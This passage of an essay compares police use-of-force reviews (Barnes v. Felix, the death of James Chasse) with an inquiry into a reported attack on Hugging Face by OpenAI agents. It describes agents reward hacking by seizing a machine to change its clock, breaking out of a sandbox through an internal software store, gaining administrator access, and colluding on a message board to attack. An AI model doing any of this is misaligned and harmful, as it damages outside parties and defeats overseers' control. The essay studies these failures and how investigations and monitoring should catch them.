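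From the first day, such a team would need guaranteed computing power on the scale METR had by its third visit. It would also need a secure room where it could use unredacted transcripts and its own reviewing model. It would need permission to rerun the models whose actions it was investigating, which METR did not have for the main model.

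## How far back to look, and whether to seek blame or lessons

Investigators who cannot read everything have to choose a starting date, and that choice can determine what they find. American courts have disagreed for years about how far back to look in police shootings. Some judged only the last few seconds before the officer fired, while others also considered the events that led to the confrontation.

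### The reasonable officer

The basic legal test comes from *Graham v. Connor*. Force during a stop or arrest violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures unless it was "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer. A court considers how serious the suspected crime was, what threat the person posed, and whether the person was resisting or running away, based on the facts the officer knew at the time. Judges must not use hindsight, because officers often have to decide in a split second.

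The test did not settle how much of the encounter counts. Federal appeals courts in four regions looked only at the moment of threat, according to Police1's *SCOTUS year in review*. Under that rule, an officer who reasonably feared for his life when he fired acted lawfully, regardless of what he had done earlier in the encounter.

### *Barnes v. Felix*

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) arose from a traffic stop near Houston in April 2016. Officer Roberto Felix pulled over Ashtian Barnes because of unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car. His head was above the roof, so he could not see inside. Two seconds after jumping, he fired the first of two shots into the car. Barnes managed to stop but died before other officers arrived.

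Two lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix, because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. They could not consider that the original offence was minor or that Felix had chosen to jump. Patrick Higginbotham, the judge who wrote the appeals court's opinion, also wrote a separate one objecting to the rule that bound him. He said he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been free to consider the whole encounter.

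The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the narrow rule, comparing it to wearing "chronological blinders". The final moment will often matter most, but earlier events can show how a reasonable officer would have understood it. Considering those events can help either side. In an earlier case, *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), police shot a driver whose car had nearly stopped. The court found the shooting justified, partly because he had just fled for five minutes, at times driving faster than 100 miles an hour.

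The court did not decide whether an officer's own role in creating the danger counts against him. Felix argued that an officer who makes a mistake does not lose the right to defend himself. Four justices wrote in a separate opinion that an officer has no safe choice when a driver suddenly pulls away, because letting the driver go, chasing the car and jumping onto it can all get someone killed.

The wider view did not change the result for Felix. In September 2025 the appeals court again found the shooting reasonable, in another opinion by Judge Higginbotham (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Backs Officer in Deadly Force Case Using New Test*, 2025). 600 Camp's *Qualified Immunity, On Remand* (2025) explains that the court relied on Barnes's refusal to obey commands, his attempt to drive away on a busy freeway and the immediate danger to Felix and the public. The Cato Institute (2025) objected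 that the decision would let officers use deadly force against anyone who flees a traffic stop, however trivial the offence. That goes further than the court's reasoning, which depended on the dangers of this particular escape. But the court kept the question from a jury, which might have given more weight to the jump. In February 2026 lawyers for Barnes's mother asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again (Fomby and Fomby, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

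A police department can settle for itself the open question of how far back a review should look. Portland, Oregon, tells its officers not to recklessly create the need for force, and its training staff examine both the force and each decision that led up to it.

### From May to July

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack officially covered events from 26 June 2026, but nearly all of its transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own report goes back at least to 20 April, when agents first left a file in the company's internal software store. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not reach. It tried to break out through the software store and failed. Within a week, other agents in training were leaving one another notes there, and by 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed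 around that time.

The next warning was the alert of 27 June. Responders had seen agents using the store to move through the network, but the on-call staff let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store and crashed it. While investigating the crash the next day, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access. It made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the first break-in at Hugging Face.

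| Where the inquiry starts | Causes it can reveal | Causes it hides |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, the first break-in | What the agents did to Hugging Face and the reasons they gave | How hundreds of agents came to be working together |
| 7 July, the restart | The impossible tasks, and how the agents found and organised one another | The earlier alerts and the decision to restart |
| 26 June, the first administrator access | The ignored alert, the shared login and the incomplete repair | How the model learned to behave this way |
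| April and May | The training rewards and the first warning | Earlier decisions, such as training the model to be so persistent |

The longer window changes the explanation. If investigators consider only July, the attack looks like the result of a badly designed test. OpenAI still calls it an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But all three had already occurred together in training in May. OpenAI also says the research model behind most of the attack had been in training while the message board and internet access were available.

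OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during part of that model's training. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this came from legitimate training in teamwork. A researcher had offered METR a similar explanation, but METR could not pursue it because the origins of the behaviour were outside its remit.

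Looking further back also shows which fixes are likely to work. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert would have helped, but in June staff received an alert and let the test run. A second change addresses this more directly by requiring staff to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would probably have stopped the test.

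Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The on-call staff should be judged without hindsight, as *Graham* requires for police officers. They were watching a test that was supposed to involve hacking, and they may not have known what the other team had seen in May. Their decision to continue could have been reasonable given what they knew, even if the company was at fault for not telling them more. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded to the early signs, and its report does not explain why the staff thought it safe to continue.

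It is also unclear how much stopping that test would have achieved. OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July, and the agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart. A pause on 27 June might only have delayed the attack, unless someone had used it to examine the model as well as the software.

An inquiry needs a limit on how far back it looks, because every decision has an earlier cause. A practical rule is to keep going back as long as a different decision by the organisation would probably have prevented the harm, and someone there could have known enough to make it. With AI, investigators can partly test whether an earlier decision made a difference. They could run saved versions of the research model from April, May and June in a closed copy of the July test. If only the later versions broke out, the likely cause would be something in the training after the earlier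 versions were saved.

### Reviews that look for lessons

Looking further back usually brings in more people, often none of whom has clearly broken a rule. *The Learning Model of Use of Force Reviews* (Thacher, 2020) describes a kind of review designed for this situation. The older kind, which Thacher calls the compliance model, checks whether an officer followed the rules. Thacher thinks these checks are still necessary but too limited, because police work is so varied that nobody can write adequate rules for all of it in advance.

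In the learning model, a department uses each incident to find problems and options it had missed. The reviewers can recommend new rules, training or equipment without deciding whether the officer was at fault. Even if they disagree about what the officer should have done, they can give officers more options in later incidents.

Thacher bases this on the philosopher John Dewey, who argued that people revise their goals as they discover what it takes to achieve them. A department should therefore treat every reform as provisional and check in later incidents whether it worked. Hospitals and airlines also look for faults in the system behind an error, but Thacher thinks policing raises harder questions of value. People disagree about how often police should stop drivers, for example, while nobody defends giving a patient the wrong drug.

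His main example is the death of James Chasse, a 42-year-old man with schizophrenia, in Portland in September 2006. Officers thought his strange behaviour was a sign of drug use and chased him when he ran. An officer about 100 pounds heavier than Chasse knocked or tackled him to the pavement and fell on or near him. After a violent struggle, officers handcuffed Chasse and restrained his legs. Paramedics then found his vital signs normal. The officers carried him, still in restraints, 30 to 40 feet to a patrol car and drove him to jail, where nurses refused to admit him. He stopped breathing on the way to hospital. An autopsy found 27 breaks in his ribs, some of which probably happened during attempts to revive him.

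A grand jury declined to bring charges. The only discipline was 80 hours of unpaid leave for two of the officers, for failing to get Chasse proper medical care. But the reviews led to much larger changes. The department decided to give all its officers 40 hours of training in dealing with people in a mental health crisis. It strengthened its training on how to end a foot chase and replaced the leaders of the transit division, where pressure to act against drugs had encouraged officers to intervene aggressively. Outside consultants also pointed out that the officers could have brought the car to Chasse instead of carrying him to it. The medical examiner's evidence suggested that carrying him had probably driven his broken ribs into his lungs, but no rule prohibited it.

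Several of the lessons came from the decision to chase him, and others from what happened after he was in restraints, so a review confined to the fall would have missed most of this.

Thacher acknowledges that the learning model has serious weaknesses. Portland's new training came too early in officers' careers, lacked realistic role-play and may have persuaded managers that they did not need a specialist crisis team. In 2010 an officer killed another man in a mental health crisis. Departments also fail to follow up on their own lessons. A 2003 investigation found that Portland had not carried out nearly half of its reviewers' recommendations for organisational change, and in Seattle the units responsible never reported back on more than half. In Washington, DC, the quality of reviews fell markedly after federal supervision ended.

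There is also no clear evidence that the model reduces force. Moderate and serious force fell by 60% in Seattle after a package of reforms that included learning reviews, but the other reforms may have caused the fall. Reform also tends to follow an unusually bad period, so some improvement would be likely anyway. Thacher replies that the reviews are valuable partly because they make a department explain its practices. That is a benefit, but a city paying for the reviews could reasonably expect fewer injuries too.

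AI companies could get more from learning reviews than police departments do. A review can start from a near miss, so OpenAI could have held one in May, when there was no victim and little reason to look for a culprit. A company can also find out quickly whether a lesson worked by running the repaired system through the same test hundreds of times, whereas Portland had to wait for its officers to meet another person in crisis.

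### What victims are owed

The first argument for accountability is that the people harmed may want to know whether someone was at fault. Barnes's mother wants a court to decide whether the officer wrongfully killed her son, and better training on traffic stops would not settle that. Hugging Face can likewise ask whether OpenAI was careless, however much OpenAI has since learned about securing its tests.

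Lessons are also easy to ignore when ignoring them has no consequences. Nobody in Seattle seems to have been held accountable when recommendations vanished. In the Chasse case, the outside consultants criticised the department for not holding supervisors responsible for a climate that contradicted its own policy. They argued that an officer's immediate supervisor often influences his tactics more than training does. If supervisors know that only the officer on the street can get into trouble, they have less reason to change what they ask of him.

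Supporters of the learning model answer that blame can end an inquiry too soon. Hospitals found that punishing a nurse for giving the wrong dose left the confusing equipment in place for the next nurse. Dismissing whoever was on call on 27 June could likewise leave the underlying problem in place at OpenAI, and would encourage the remaining staff to write less down.

### Sharing evidence between separate inquiries

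Some departments try to hold officers accountable and also draw lessons by running separate inquiries into the same event. Portland's consultants recommended in 2003 that every review of a shooting or death in custody do both. The two purposes need somewhat different evidence. A grand jury needs to know whether an officer committed a crime, whereas people looking for lessons may need to know why nobody moved a patrol car.

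The inquiries can still interfere with each other. After Chasse's death, the private ambulance company would not let internal affairs interview its paramedics, apparently because it feared their answers might hurt it in a lawsuit. The county's lawyers would not let a sheriff's deputy speak until he had testified in a civil case. Portland accepted the legal risk and let its own officers be interviewed. Evidence can also arrive too late. The civil suit produced a jail recording in which the officer who brought Chasse down used the word "tackle", but this came years after the death, when the department had already exonerated him.

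AI companies will have similar difficulties. OpenAI's outside lawyers hired experts, including CrowdStrike, to help them respond. That is normal after a break-in, but American law often lets a company keep work done for its lawyers out of court, so some of the most useful analysis may never reach the other inquiries.

Part of the problem is easier to solve with AI, because every inquiry can have its own complete copy of the logs. Employees' statements are harder to handle. The *Garrity* rule protects compelled statements to public employers, so an engineer at a private company cannot count on it. A law could prevent what staff tell a learning review from being used against them personally, while leaving the logs, alerts and messages available to courts. An engineer could then explain a bad decision without helping prosecutors, who could still prove a case from the records.

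### Blame when the actor is a model

Blaming a person usually means judging their conduct and imposing some consequence. With a model, only the judgement makes much sense, because retraining is a repair and does not compensate anybody. A finding that a model acted recklessly is still useful, because other copies will probably behave the same way.

The finding must not replace questions about people. Both "the model did it" and "the test was badly configured" can excuse a company, and the latter was roughly Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents. An inquiry should reach a separate finding on each of four subjects.

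| Subject | What to ask | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's conduct | Did it recognise a limit and cross it anyway? | Instructions, transcripts and reruns |
| The developer's training choices | Did training reward this behaviour, and did anyone know? | Training tasks, reward records, saved versions and records of decisions |
| The operator's configuration | Did the setup make harm easy or likely? | Settings, permissions, active safeguards and the history of changes |
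| The managers' response to warnings | Who knew what, when, and who could have stopped it? | Alerts, internal messages, escalation rules and interviews |

The evidence on the first subject is fairly strong in the OpenAI case. The agents had instructions to use only one specified weakness in their target. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Such a high figure suggests that the copies shared a tendency, although they may have mistaken other agents' requests for legitimate instructions.

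The rewards in training are good evidence against the developer's choices, but OpenAI has published only selected examples and charts. An outsider would need the full records to see how often agents received such rewards and whether staff noticed them before July.

The operator is whoever sets up and runs the agent. OpenAI was both developer and operator, but when a furniture shop uses an agent, the shop is the operator. In Anthropic's incidents, an outside supplier had built the tests. OpenAI gave its agents a shared login, turned off safeguards and allowed some of them to reason for far longer than its products permit. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI's choices helped create the danger, as the officer's jump onto the doorsill did. The Supreme Court may hesitate to hold the jump against an officer who then has to defend himself, but that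 reason doesn't excuse a company running a test.

The least is known about the managers. OpenAI plans to define who can pause an activity and who must be told about misbehaviour, which suggests these responsibilities were unclear before. Only internal messages and interviews could show whether the people on duty lacked information, lacked authority or misjudged the risk.

A learning review does not have to assign these findings shares of responsibility that add up to 100%. Better training alone might have prevented the attack, and so might better safeguards, so each failure could be fully worth correcting. A court dividing damages may have to assign shares, as the Miami jury did when it held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash. In a learning review, arguing over percentages would only delay the corrections.
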